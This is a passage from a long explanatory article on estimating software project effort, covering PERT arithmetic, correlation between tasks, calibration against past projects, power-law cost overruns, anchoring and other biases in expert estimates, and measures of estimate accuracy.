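The normal curve is a poor guide if one task dominates. Suppose one of the 20 tasks has values of 5, 10 and 80 days instead. Its weighted estimate is 20.8 days and its standard deviation is 12.5, so it accounts for 54% of the project's variance. Bernhardsson (2019) argues in *Why software projects take longer than you think* that adding up estimates rarely works for more than a few tasks, because very skewed ones dominate the total. This is a fair objection to adding most likely values or medians, but means add correctly however skewed the tasks are. His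 advice to look for the most uncertain tasks is still useful. The manager would learn more from a few days spent testing the 80-day risk than from better estimates of the other 19 tasks.

### Why software tasks overrun together

The 175-day budget assumes that a delay on one task doesn't make delays on others more likely. This is rarely true of software projects. The same team does most of the tasks, so if the developers are less experienced than the estimator assumed, every task takes longer. A misread requirement can affect the screens, the database and the tests. If one optimistic person estimated all 20 tasks, all 20 figures are probably too low.

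A correlation of *r* between every pair of *n* tasks multiplies the variance of the total by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, as it does with the errors of a panel's members. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 142.2 × (1 + 19 × 0.3) = 953, and the standard deviation is 30.9 days. The 90% budget rises to 200 days.

| Correlation between tasks | Expected total, days | Standard deviation, days | 90% budget, days | Chance of finishing within 120 days |
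|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 11.9 | 175 | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 160 | 20.3 | 186 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 160 | 30.9 | 200 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 160 | 42.0 | 214 | 17% |

Correlation doesn't change the expected total, but it makes both very good and very bad results more likely.

Assuming independence also makes a project look safer the more tasks it has. The standard deviation is 7.5% of the total for 20 independent tasks and 3.3% for 100. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks, it falls only from 19.3% to 18.5%, and it stays above 18.3% however many tasks there are.

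Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, explain the correlation by a factor that all tasks in a project share. This factor multiplies each task's own independent time, so a factor of 1.2 makes every task take 20% longer. For the 20 tasks here, a shared factor with a standard deviation of about 18% produces a correlation of 0.3. A manager whose projects regularly come in a fifth above or below the usual level has good reason to use a correlation of about 0.3. Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012), in *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, checked records from several sources and confirmed that this model can describe how tasks within a project depend on each other.

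Some dependencies raise the expected total as well. In one of Jørgensen's examples, a project has ten user stories, each most likely to take 10 hours, and five supporting activities such as testing and administration, each most likely to take 20% of the time spent on the stories. Adding the most likely values gives 200 hours. A simulation that treats all the activities as independent gives a mean of 251 hours and a 90% budget of 290. When the supporting activities grow with the stories, the mean rises to 288 and the 90% budget to 361. The stories take about 131 hours on average, so a testing allowance calculated from 100 hours is too small.

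The meaning of the low and high values matters as much as the correlation. If 4 and 20 days are the 5th and 95th percentiles, Perry and Greig's weights give a mean of 10.1 days per task, and dividing the range by 3.2 gives a standard deviation of 5 days.

| What 4 and 20 mean | Expected total, days | 90% budget if independent | 90% budget with correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limits | 160 | 175 | 200 |
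| 5th and 95th percentiles | 201 | 230 | 276 |

### Effort and completion dates

The order of the tasks doesn't affect the total effort, but it does affect the completion date, especially where several tasks must finish before the next step can start.

Suppose two developers each do one task and the release needs both. Each task has an even chance of taking 6 or 10 days, so each takes 8 on average. The four equally likely combinations are:

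| First task, days | Second task, days | Release on day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |

The release comes on day 9 on average, not day 8, because it is early only if both developers finish early. The expected effort is still 16 days.

If a release depends on two independent tasks run in parallel, each estimated at 4 days at best, 6 most likely and 20 at worst, the expected release under PERT's beta distribution is about day 9.5. Each task has a 56% chance of finishing within its expected duration of 8 days, so the chance that both do is 31%. With five such tasks, the expected release is about day 11. The delay is slightly smaller if the tasks tend to run early or late together.

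PERT's standard calculation follows only the longest path through the project and ignores the chance that a slightly shorter one will finish later. Mosaic Projects quotes PERT's designers admitting in 1959 that the expected times were "always too small". They accepted this because their data were rough and they needed fast calculations. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* used simulation to measure the errors in simple examples from two textbooks, and found them large enough to raise serious questions about PERT's completion dates. Roos and den Hertog (2020) still list overly optimistic durations among the method's drawbacks, along with the assumption of independence.

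Trietsch and Baker think researchers have paid too much attention to the delay where paths meet. They consider it less serious than assuming independence and failing to check estimates against past results.

### Calibrating the total with past projects

Trietsch and Baker replace PERT's beta curve with a lognormal one, which has no upper limit. They measure a task's uncertainty as its standard deviation divided by its mean. In the records they examined, this ratio was at least 0.37, typically about 1 and sometimes above 2. For the 4-6-20 task it is only 0.33. With a ratio of 1, each 8-day task would have a standard deviation of 8 days, and the total for 20 independent tasks would have one of 36 days instead of 11.9.

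Their method takes both the bias and the correlation from past projects:

1. For each finished task, divide the actual time by the estimate and take the natural logarithm.
2. Correct for early finishes that people reported as exactly on time.
3. Calculate the mean and the standard deviation of the logarithms separately for each past project.
4. Pick one past project at random, draw a ratio for each new task using that project's mean and standard deviation, and multiply the new estimates by these ratios.
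5. Add up the results, and repeat steps 4 and 5 many times.

If past tasks usually took longer than estimated, the new total rises accordingly. The correlation between tasks comes from the differences between past projects, so nobody has to guess it.

Trietsch and Baker tested this on two groups of projects, each from one organisation with one manager. In the first group, eight of the nine projects exceeded the totals that PERT's calculation would have given as "90% certain". With calibration, eight of the nine would have stayed within their totals. Optimistic estimates caused most of PERT's failure. In the second group, of five projects, the main fault was the assumption of independence. For three of the five, PERT's calculation gave less than a 1% chance of a total as low or as high as the actual one. Both samples are small, and the test calibrated each project on the others in its group,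 whether or not they had finished first.

Colin and Vanhoucke (2015), in *Empirical Perspective on Activity Durations for Project-Management Simulation Studies*, tested the lognormal model on 24 other projects, mostly in construction, and it fitted 13 of them. Twelve of those 13 fitted only after corrections for rounding or for tasks reported as exactly on time. In one building project, workers reported 35 of 71 tasks as exactly on time. The lognormal curve is therefore a reasonable starting point, but a team should compare it with its own records. Baker and Trietsch (2024), in *Research Notes for Chapter 19 in Principles of Sequencing and Scheduling*, also cite an independent case in which NASA successfully used some of the same models.

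A manager can do a simpler version by hand, using project totals. Suppose a company's last five projects took 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.9 times the sum of their weighted estimates. The average ratio is 1.3, so the 160-day estimate becomes 208 days. The ratios have a standard deviation of 0.38, or 61 days on this project, which gives a 90% budget of about 286 days. Five projects are too few to determine the standard deviation precisely, but unlike the 175-day budget, this one takes the company's past results into account.

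Past ratios help only if the new project resembles the old ones. Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) analyses records from Kultrix, a small Ukrainian software studio, from June 2025 to October 2026. Tasks took 5.6 hours on average, and about half an hour less when the person had access to a language model. The studio's estimates were unusually accurate, which its owner attributes to building a clickable prototype before estimating. A team that has changed its tools or its way of estimating should rely mainly on its most recent projects.

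Companies without their own records can use data from elsewhere. Shape of Code also describes data released in 2026 that gives estimated and actual times for 679,904 tasks from 1,211 software projects. Trietsch and Baker accept such general data as a stopgap, but warn that it gives wider ranges because it includes the differences between organisations.

### Forgotten tasks and extreme overruns

The project total includes only the tasks on the list. Most of the library panel forgot the data migration, and no formula could have added it, because each task's high value allows only for trouble with that task.

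Calibration with task ratios also misses forgotten tasks, because a task that nobody estimated has no ratio. Colin and Vanhoucke had to remove such tasks from their data before fitting the curve. Ratios of whole-project totals include forgotten work, so they are worth using alongside task ratios.

Very large overruns are a separate problem. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses data on 5,392 IT projects completed between 2002 and 2014, with both estimated and actual costs for 4,677 of them. The median project cost exactly what was estimated, but the average ratio of actual to estimated cost was 1.8. The most extreme case was a job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

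Of the 4,677 projects, 495 (11%) cost more than twice their estimate. The article's figure of 26.5% is those 495 projects as a share of the 1,870 that overran, as Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues explained in *Author's clarification* (2023).

Above a ratio of 2, the overruns follow a power law, in which extreme values become rarer much more slowly than on a normal curve. Among projects that cost more than double, the share that cost more than *x* times the estimate is

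(*x* / 2)^(−1.3).

This gives 41% for a ratio of 4 and 12% for a ratio of 10. Above 10, the real projects did worse than the formula predicts.

The 20-task project can't produce such results, because PERT treats 20 days as the maximum for each task. The total therefore can't exceed 400 days, which is 3.3 times the sum of the most likely values. On the fitted curve, about 5% of IT projects go beyond that ratio. On a normal curve with a correlation of 0.3, the chance of an overrun to 240 days, twice the sum of the most likely values, is only about one in 200. About one in nine of the real projects more than doubled their estimates. The comparison is reasonable because the organisations usually presented those estimates as the most likely cost.

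Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that dependencies between the parts of a system cause the extreme cases, because a fault in one part forces changes in many others. Their simulation of 300 components produced a power law through this process. But they had to assume that an overrun passes at full size to every connected component, so the simulation shows only that the explanation is possible.

The data have limits too. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached took part, although US government agencies supplied about half of the projects. The sample also left out cancelled projects, and including them would probably have made the results worse. Most of the figures are for cost, with effort data for only 158 projects. Some ratios may be higher because customers asked for more. A good fit to a power law doesn't prove that the curve is exactly right, but the count of projects that more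 than doubled their estimates doesn't depend on any curve, and it is far higher than PERT's arithmetic allows.

If the power law holds, a standard deviation calculated from past overruns won't converge as more projects are added. A company with ten times as many projects on record should expect its worst overrun to be about six times as large. Adding 1.28 standard deviations then gives little protection against the worst cases. A manager can't hold enough in reserve for a project that costs ten times its estimate, but can set a spending limit at which work stops until someone reviews the project.

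### Simulating the total

A computer can find the total by running the project many times with random numbers, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. For the 20 tasks, it would work like this:

1. Draw a shared factor for the whole project.
2. Draw a time for each task from its own curve and multiply it by the shared factor.
3. Add the times to get the total effort. For a completion date, start each task only when all the tasks it depends on have finished.
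4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the totals.
5. Read off the 9,000th total as the 90% budget.

The simulation adds little to the effort estimate in this example. A lognormal total with a mean of 160 days and a standard deviation of 30.9 has a 90% budget of 201 days, compared with 200 on the normal curve. Simulation is more useful when one task dominates, when testing grows with development, or when parallel paths meet.

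A simulation can't correct the three values, and running it more times makes the total more precise but no more accurate. Five of the companies that Jørgensen surveyed gave him usable ranges, and the typical minimum and maximum were 80% and 120% of the most likely effort. With such a symmetrical range, the PERT formula returns the most likely value, and a simulation also centres the total on the sum of the most likely values.

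Trietsch and Baker note that commercial risk-analysis programs treat risks as independent unless the user enters correlations, and that no established method exists for judging these without past data. A manager who enters none will get a smooth chart with a 90% budget of about 175 days.

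## What distorts the estimates, and which corrections work

A simulation can only combine the figures people give it, and those figures depend on more than the work being estimated. In experiments, estimates for the same software have changed with a number the customer mentioned, the length of the specification and the size of the task the estimator had just looked at. In most of these experiments, people had a few minutes in a seminar to make their estimates. When researchers paid companies to estimate in their usual way, most of the effects were smaller.

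### Numbers that people have already seen

*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes an anchoring experiment in which professionals at an estimation seminar all estimated the same system. One group read that the customer thought 1,000 hours was reasonable, another read 50 hours instead, and a third saw no figure. Both figures came with a warning that the customer knew very little about the effort involved and that the estimators should not let the figure influence them.

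Estimates averaged 555 hours in the group given the high figure, 456 in the group given no figure, and 99 in the group given the low figure. Most of the professionals said afterwards that the figure had not affected them at all. The low figure distorted the estimates far more than the high one here, but high figures can matter too. Grimstad's *Estimering av systemutviklingsarbeid* (2008) reports a similar experiment in which a customer's figure of 1,000 hours raised the average estimate from 233 hours to 385.

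A number can distort an estimate even if it has nothing to do with the work. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then guessed what percentage of United Nations members were African. The median guess was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, list three explanations for why a number seen beforehand skews an estimate, and all three may be partly right. People give weight to what others tell them. They also start from the number and stop adjusting too soon. Finally, the number brings matching experiences to mind, so someone who reads "50 hours" remembers small, quick jobs. A warning that the customer is ignorant addresses only the first explanation, which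 may be why warnings do so little.

A team's own earlier estimate can also be an anchor. In a study summarised in Jørgensen's review of expert estimation, an early estimate based on little information strongly influenced the later one, even though the estimators were told not to use it. This is a problem for any company that follows the usual advice to estimate again once the requirements are clear. According to *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a review of the research, managers who anchor on a low first estimate overrate the team's productivity and then press the developers to catch up with an unrealistic schedule.

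### How the manager asks

The wording of a question can anchor an estimate without anyone noticing. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked 54 people at a web-development company about the same system. Half estimated how many hours it would take. The others estimated how many of its user stories the company could finish in the first 30 hours, and then how many more hours the rest would need. The median total was 220 hours in the first group and 85 in the second.

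A second experiment with other professionals gave medians of 200 and 120 hours, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.19). After further experiments, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik concluded that the 30 hours acted as an anchor. This matters for agile teams, which often plan by asking how much work fits into the next cycle.

The wording of a request also affects the estimate. Developers gave lower estimates for a change described as a "minor extension" than for the same change described as "new functionality". Grimstad compared specifications that used words people associate with small tasks with specifications that used words suggesting large ones. Developers who rated their own skill as low typically estimated 65 hours with the first wording and 250 with the second. The effect was smaller among those who rated their skill as high, who typically estimated 27 and 50 hours.

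### Text that has nothing to do with the effort

Jørgensen gave one group of software engineering students a one-page specification for a programming task. Another group received the same text spread over seven pages with wide margins, larger type and double spacing. The first group estimated 117 hours on average, and the second estimated 173. The students seem to have judged the amount of work by the length of the document.

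In one experiment with professionals, adding details about the users' office programs, their passwords and the design of other systems raised the average estimate from 20 to 39 hours, although none of these details affected the work. Even a requirement that the specification has explicitly dropped can raise an estimate. Grimstad asked one group to estimate four requirements, and another group to estimate the same four plus a fifth that they were told to ignore. The second group's average was at least 50% higher.

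### What people compare the task with

Estimators often ask how much bigger or smaller a new piece of work is than another one. Jørgensen showed in *Relative Estimation of Software Development Effort* that the answer depends on which of the two comes first in the question.

He gave 69 developers the specifications of a research database that had taken more than 200 hours to build and a party registration page that had taken fewer than 20. One group estimated how many fewer hours the small system would need than the large one, and their median answer was 40. The other group estimated how many more hours the large system would need than the small one, and their median was 80. The true difference was at least 180 hours. Both groups then estimated the large system. The first group, which had used it as the point of comparison, gave a median of 64 hours, and the second gave 150.

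Jørgensen explains this with Tversky's theory of similarity, which holds that people go through the features of the thing they are judging and neglect features that only the reference has. A developer who uses the large system as the reference therefore overlooks much of what makes it large.

Asking for one system as a percentage of another may have a different effect, lowering the estimate for whichever system is not the reference. When 34 developers compared two systems of about equal size, those who used system C as the reference put system D at 78% of C, while those who used D as the reference put C at 70% of D. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Jørgensen suspects that people read the question "what percentage?" as a hint that the answer is below 100.

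The choice of reference also affects story points. Of 62 developers, some were given a small story as a 10-point reference and rated a much larger one at 23 points, or 2.3 times the size. The rest were given the large story as the 10-point reference and rated the small one at 3, which makes the large one 3.3 times the size. The large story had taken at least three times the effort. Here, too, the result was just short of significance (p = 0.06). Jørgensen advises teams not to use a small story as their reference, and an unpublished follow-up with 21 Polish professionals suggested that a medium-sized one works best.

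### The order of the tasks

People compare tasks even when nobody asks them to. Grimstad and Jørgensen, in *A Preliminary Study of Sequence Effects in Judgment-based Software Development Work-Effort Estimation*, had 56 professionals estimate a medium-sized system for storing information about scientific articles. Half had just estimated a very small task (median 24 hours), and the others a large one (median 550 hours). The median estimate for the medium-sized system was 95 hours after the small task and about 190 after the large one.

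A repeat with 17 people at another company gave 72 and 90 hours, a difference in the same direction but not statistically significant. The participants had only about 20 minutes for both estimates and could not consult past data or colleagues, so the effect was probably near its strongest in this experiment.

The order of requirements within a specification can also affect the estimate. In one of Grimstad's experiments, the estimate was 46.5 hours when the four requirements ran from easy to hard and 65 hours when they ran from hard to easy. A sensible precaution is to start with a medium-sized task and avoid jumping between very large and very small ones.

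### The same person on another day

Some of the error is random. For *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen paid seven experienced consultants to estimate 60 small tasks on a web system in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks appeared twice, hidden among the others.

The researchers compared 42 pairs of estimates, each pair made by one consultant for the same task in two different sessions. For each pair, they measured how far the higher estimate exceeded the lower one, so estimates of 10 and 15 hours differed by 50%. The median difference was 50% and the mean was 71%. One consultant estimated a task at 80 hours and later at 30. Another went from 16 to 40 on the same task. Every consultant at least doubled or halved an estimate once.

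Even when the researchers summed each person's six estimates, the median difference between the first and second totals was 36%. They also calculated that if the true effort for each task lay exactly midway between a person's two estimates, those estimates would still be off by about 20% on average.

The experiment's specifications were precise and contained little irrelevant text, which favoured consistency. But the sample was small, with seven people, and so were the tasks.

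### Technical and non-technical staff

Moløkken-Østvold found that, among the 20 professionals who estimated the encyclopaedia website, the project managers and developers were significantly more optimistic, and less realistic, than the sales managers and user analysts.

This looks odd, since the developers knew most about building websites. But people who know how to do a job tend to imagine each step going well, while people who don't can only recall how long such projects usually take. Experiments outside software support this explanation. People drew more on past experience when predicting someone else's work than their own, and their predictions of other people's work were more realistic.

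The finding about roles comes from only one project at one company. In Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik's experiment, designers, developers and managers gave similar estimates, although most of the non-developers rated their own competence as poor. A manager has reason to include non-technical people on a panel, but not to assume that their estimates are better.

### Smaller effects in real companies

Seminar participants who have only a few minutes may rely on whatever stands out in the text. To test whether the effects persist under ordinary working conditions, Jørgensen and Grimstad paid 46 software companies, mostly in Eastern Europe and Asia, an average of about $1,500 each to estimate the same five projects. The companies did not know they were in an experiment. For each manipulation, the researchers randomly assigned each company either the original specification or a changed one.

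The table compares the field results with the seminar and student experiments. The laboratory figures compare averages and the field figures compare medians.

| Change to the specification | Effect in the laboratory | Effect in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Same text on fewer pages | −32% (173 to 117 hours) | −11% (330 to 295 hours) |
| Customer expects a very low cost | −78% (456 to 99 hours) | −24% (956 to 724 hours) |
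| Customer wants the system in three weeks | Slightly larger than in the field | −34% (214 to 142 hours) |

The customer's low figure was roughly a tenth of what people estimated without it in both settings, so a milder anchor doesn't explain the smaller effect in the field. More time, more experience and the companies' normal procedures probably all helped reduce the effect. In an early presentation of the results, Jørgensen called the 24% drop significant. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Jørgensen and Grimstad, 2011) reports that only the short schedule caused a large, statistically significant decrease.

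A three-week deadline should, if anything, increase the effort, because more people have to work in parallel and coordinate. Some companies may have assumed that the customer would accept a simpler product, but wishful thinking is also a plausible cause of the lower estimates. *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, a summary of the study, concludes that companies largely cope with plainly irrelevant text. Relevant details that mislead the estimator, such as a deadline, are the greater danger.

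### What a panel can remove

A panel can reduce errors that differ between its members, but not errors that they all share.

| Source of error | Can a panel reduce it? |
|---|---|
| One person's variation from day to day | Yes, by averaging |
| A forgotten task | Yes, if one member remembers it and the panel compares task lists |
| The optimism of technical staff | Partly, if the panel includes other roles |
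| The order of the tasks | Partly, if members work through them in different orders |
| A misleading comparison | Partly, if members use different past projects |
| A customer's figure that everyone has seen | No |
| A specification padded with irrelevant text | No |
| Pressure to win the bid | No |

The advice to vary the order is an inference from the experiments, none of which tested it on a panel. Jørgensen does recommend combining estimates from people who answered differently worded questions, because some may then estimate too high and others too low.

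The library panel shows why a shared anchor is hard to detect. Suppose every member had read a low figure from the library's director, and it had reduced each final estimate by 24%, as in the field experiment. The average would have fallen from 740 hours to about 562, but the highest estimate would still have been 1.6 times the lowest. The panel would therefore have met its stopping rule without noticing the anchor's effect.

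Pressure to win a bid is worse, since it continues after the estimate is made. Jørgensen's review includes a consultant's example in which a manager asks how long some new screens will take. The developer says six weeks, the manager is appalled, and the developer offers four, although nothing about the screens has changed. Jørgensen found no software study that measured how mixing bids and estimates affects accuracy, but research in other fields indicates that such conflicting goals make predictions less realistic.

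Some of this pressure may come from the estimator rather than the manager. The research blog It Will Never Work in Theory (2012) describes experiments by Jørgensen and Grimstad, with hundreds of paid developers in several countries, on whether such biases are purely errors in thinking or come partly from a wish to please. Jørgensen and Grimstad propose that people who see themselves mainly through their relations with others search harder for hidden messages in a request and have more trouble ignoring irrelevant context.

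Competition adds an error that no single company can see. Customers often choose a low bid, so the winner is likely to be a company that underestimated the work, even if the bids were realistic on average.

### Taking target figures out of the brief

The most reliable correction comes before anyone estimates. Jørgensen recommends three steps:

1. Someone who will not estimate prepares the brief and removes misleading and irrelevant information, such as the customer's budget.
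2. People who have not seen the removed information estimate the most likely effort. Anyone who knows the desired answer stays out.
3. The estimators then read the less important material and change the estimate only if they have a very good reason.

If the result is too high for the customer, the company reduces the functionality and estimates again. It doesn't reduce the estimate.

Someone other than the estimator has to remove irrelevant text from a specification before the estimator reads it. Grimstad reports an experiment in which developers typically estimated 40 hours when the specification contained irrelevant text and 25 hours when it did not. A third group marked the relevant parts in yellow before estimating, and their typical estimate was still 40 hours. A fourth group blacked out the irrelevant parts and typically estimated 35 hours. The developers in these last two groups could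 tell which text was irrelevant, but they had already read it. Jørgensen and Grimstad conclude in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort* that avoiding exposure is the only really effective remedy.

Given the field results, a company short of time should first keep budgets, deadlines and earlier estimates from the panel, and worry less about irrelevant paragraphs. The manager can consider the deadline later, when turning the effort estimate into a schedule.

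### Training people to resist anchors

Shepperd and colleagues tested whether training helps when everyone has already heard the customer's figure. Their data cover 410 professional developers in seven countries, 118 of whom had just attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on bias in judgement, including anchoring.

Each developer answered one of two randomly chosen questions about their last project: whether they had written fewer than 200 lines of code per hour, or whether they had written more than one line per hour. All of them then estimated their actual productivity.

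To compare the two groups fairly, the researchers left out three countries with unusually high or low estimates. The median estimate without the workshop was 100 lines per hour after the high number and 10 after the low one, compared with 30 and 10 with the workshop. Training therefore sharply reduced the effect of the high number, although the high number still tripled the median estimate. The standard deviation of the trained developers' estimates was also about a third as large.

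These results are encouraging, but several doubts remain. The researchers randomized which number each developer saw but not who attended the workshop, so differences between companies may explain part of the improvement. Nobody knew the developers' true productivity. The workshop also covered over-optimism, which may have led developers to lower any high figure, whether or not an anchor had caused it. The low number had the same effect on the median with or without training, which matters because a customer's figure is usually too low. The developers answered straight after the workshop, and Shepperd and colleagues warn that the benefit may not last.

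Attempts to reduce bias in other fields have had mixed results. One training programme modestly reduced several biases, including anchoring. A study of oil and gas professionals found that awareness of biases reduced overconfidence but not anchoring, and a review of medical training found no good evidence of any benefit.

Recent research has turned to related activities. *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making* (2025) is an experiment with students and practitioners making decisions about software architecture, and *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) deals with people who program with language models. Both concern judgements other than effort estimates, so a manager can't assume that their results apply to estimation.

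### Asking about ideal conditions first

Changing the questions may work better than a lecture. When people give a most likely estimate, they often assume that nothing will interrupt them. Jørgensen therefore proposes two questions in *Contrasting Ideal and Realistic Conditions*. The developer first estimates the effort needed at full productivity and without disturbances. The manager then points out that real projects aren't like that and asks for the most likely effort.

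Jørgensen tested this in three experiments with software professionals, the first with 53 developers. In all three, the most likely estimates were higher with the two questions than with the usual single question, and he judged the higher figures more realistic.

One group began instead with a minimum, which they defined as an effort with only a 5% chance of being too high, but this did not have that benefit. Asking for the low value first in the PERT formula is therefore no substitute for describing ideal conditions. The benefit seems to come from contrasting two situations rather than from simply having a smaller number.

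### Checklists and self-criticism

On the library panel, a checklist with the line "moving old data" might have reminded the four members who forgot that task.

Jørgensen wrote in his 2004 review that many software companies considered checklists one of their most useful tools, but he could find no study of how different checklists affected the accuracy of software estimates. The small student experiment by Passing and Shepperd, in which a checklist raised the estimates, is a partial exception. Most of the support for checklists comes from outside software estimation. In medicine, a checklist brought general radiologists up to the level of specialists in reading breast X-rays. Other experiments found that people underestimate whatever a list leaves out, so a short checklist may make estimators think their estimates are more complete than they are.

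A manager can also ask estimators to criticise their own figures. Jørgensen had 13 professionals estimate a system that lets hospital nurses swap shifts, list reasons why the estimate might be wrong, then reconsider it. They listed 4.3 reasons on average. Nine raised their estimates, four of them by more than 25%, and the other four lowered theirs. The average increase was only 10%. Nobody built the system, so it is unknown whether the changes improved accuracy. The exercise takes a few minutes and is worth doing, but it won't correct an estimate that is half of what it should be.

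### Estimating the whole project separately

Comparing a new project with a finished one accounts for forgotten tasks, as ratios of project totals do. It also makes the estimator consider how the finished project went, not only how the new one should go.

Tests on software give this approach some support. In one study from Jørgensen's review, professionals who added up task estimates were more optimistic than those who estimated the project as a whole. In another, an expert who worked by analogy was more accurate than experts who broke the work down. Connolly and Dean found that dividing the work improved accuracy in only one of their two experiments. But estimating a whole project requires a similar one for comparison, and Jørgensen observed teams that struggled because they couldn't find one.

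Even with a good match, people tend to adjust too little for the differences. In a study of 25 students and 19 projects, the most accurate estimates came from letting people choose the comparison and a simple formula make the adjustment. Suppose the library's supplier once built a similar system with 25 screens in 1,000 hours, and the new one needs 24. The formula gives

1,000 × 24 / 25 = 960 hours.

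The panel's task list gave 740 hours. The 220-hour gap is a reason to check the old project's records for work missing from the list, such as staff training. If the panel finds nothing, it can average the two figures, which gives 850 hours.

Jørgensen recommends using both methods and keeping them independent. If the panel hears "960 hours" before it has finished its task list, the figure becomes another anchor. One or two people who aren't on the panel can make the comparison.

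### Recorded data

People who estimate from memory tend to recall the most recent or most similar project, which may have gone unusually well. Written records show how a whole group of projects turned out. In a survey of 112 software organisations, cost overruns were more common where people relied on memory instead of documented data. This doesn't establish that relying on memory caused the overruns, because organisations that keep records may be better run in other ways.

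In a direct test, 14 student projects built the same software, and those that used a database of earlier experience estimated no more accurately than the rest. Having the data available isn't enough, just as recalling past overruns did not lead the Norwegian teams to widen their ranges.

Experiments outside software suggest that people set aside their own record when they make predictions, even when they know it. Canadians who expected a tax refund said they usually sent in their forms about two weeks before the deadline, but predicted that this year they would do it a month before. Only 30% met their prediction, and on average they finished two weeks before the deadline, as usual. An estimator should therefore adjust the new total using the ratios from past projects, instead of just keeping the record in mind.

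Records of individual estimators are also useful. Jørgensen and colleagues found that the more optimistic of two professionals on earlier tasks was more optimistic again in 68% of cases. Yet only four of the 18 project leaders Jørgensen surveyed considered past accuracy when choosing estimators.

### Feedback

Using the record to tell people how wrong their estimates were did not improve accuracy in the only software study of this that Jørgensen found in 2004, or in most experiments in other fields. A developer who learns that an estimate was 30% too low doesn't learn what to do differently. Such feedback does help people judge how uncertain their estimates are, as the rising hit rates in Jørgensen and Teigen's experiment showed.

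Studies outside software suggest that feedback improves estimates when it explains which events and conditions affected the effort. A team can collect this information in a short review after each project, but may still draw the wrong lesson. If inexperienced developers use a new tool and the project overruns, the team may conclude that new tools slow down beginners, although the same project could easily have gone well. People also tend to credit accurate estimates to their own skill and blame inaccurate ones on circumstances.

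Months may pass between an estimate and its result, which makes learning even harder. Small tasks finish sooner, so a team that wants to learn should compare its estimates with actual hours every week or two.

Jørgensen advises making the accuracy of estimates one of the criteria for judging a project, without attaching a reward or punishment to it. In software studies, accuracy improved when it counted in people's evaluations, but this may be partly because developers can cut or add features until the work matches the estimate. In other fields, strong pressure to be accurate made difficult judgements worse.

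## How accurate expert estimates have proved

A company that wants to judge its estimates has to turn each miss into a number, and the usual measures can rank the same two projects in opposite order. Moløkken-Østvold describes three of them, all of which ignore the direction of the error:

- error relative to the actual effort = |actual − estimate| / actual
- error relative to the estimate = |actual − estimate| / estimate
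- balanced error = |actual − estimate| / the smaller of the two

In his example, two projects each have an estimate of 1,000 hours. Project A takes 500 hours and project B takes 2,000.

| Measure | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Error relative to the actual effort | 100% | 50% |
| Error relative to the estimate | 50% | 100% |
| Balanced error | 100% | 100% |

Researchers have mostly divided the error by the actual effort, which makes A look like the worse estimate. A customer who had to pay for B's extra 1,000 hours would probably consider B worse.

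The measure also affects which estimate earns the best score. Suppose a project has an even chance of taking 500 or 2,000 hours. The table gives the average error for three possible estimates:

| Estimate, hours | Relative to the actual effort | Relative to the estimate | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 37.5% | 150% | 150% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 150% | 37.5% | 150% |

A developer whose bonus depends on the error relative to the actual effort should estimate 500 hours. The developer should estimate 2,000 if the bonus depends on the error relative to the estimate, and 1,000 if it depends on the balanced error. None of these measures rewards estimating the mean, 1,250 hours, which is the figure to add into a project total. Averaging the squared errors in hours would reward it, but then one large project can outweigh dozens of small ones.

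A company also needs to know whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low. If the errors keep their plus and minus signs, those of projects A and B average zero, so the estimates have no bias even though both are far off. The company can use past ratios to correct a bias, but not a mix of overestimates and underestimates.

Finally, the company has to decide which estimate to score. Moløkken-Østvold used the most likely estimate at the time of the decision to start the project. Bids are made under too much pressure to be a fair test of forecasting, and when later estimates are made, the team already knows part of the outcome.

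### Work that changes to match the estimate

An estimate can look accurate only because the team cut some of the planned work. If a team estimates 100 hours and finishes in 100 after dropping a report that would have taken another 20, the estimate appears to have no error, even though the full plan would have taken 120 hours.

Task records contain signs of such adjustment, as developers who may enter any number still prefer round ones. Shape of Code's *Estimating using a granular sequence of values* (2021) found in three sets of records that each of the most common estimates was about 1.65 times the one below it, close to the spacing of the Fibonacci numbers that many planning poker teams use. Even a perfect forecaster limited to these values would have a balanced error of up to about 28%.

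Shape of Code found that the actual times for tasks estimated at 30, 60 or 120 minutes bunch at round numbers, whereas they should spread out smoothly if developers worked without regard to their estimates. Some developers may hurry to finish on time, others may slow down when they have time to spare, and some may round the hours they log, but the records don't show which of these happened.

Jørgensen cites a simulation study in which people managed a software project. When they had an over-optimistic estimate and a strong reason to meet it, they acted in ways that made the estimate more realistic. A company that scores its estimates should therefore also record what the team delivered, or it may reward people for cutting features.

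### Overruns up to 2004

The older surveys agree fairly well, subject to these cautions. Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen reviewed the published surveys, then interviewed senior managers at 18 Norwegian companies and the managers of 52 projects in 2003.

| | Projects over their effort estimate | Average effort overrun | Projects over their schedule | Average schedule overrun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
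| Earlier surveys in several countries | 60–80% | 30–40% | 65–80% | 20–25% |
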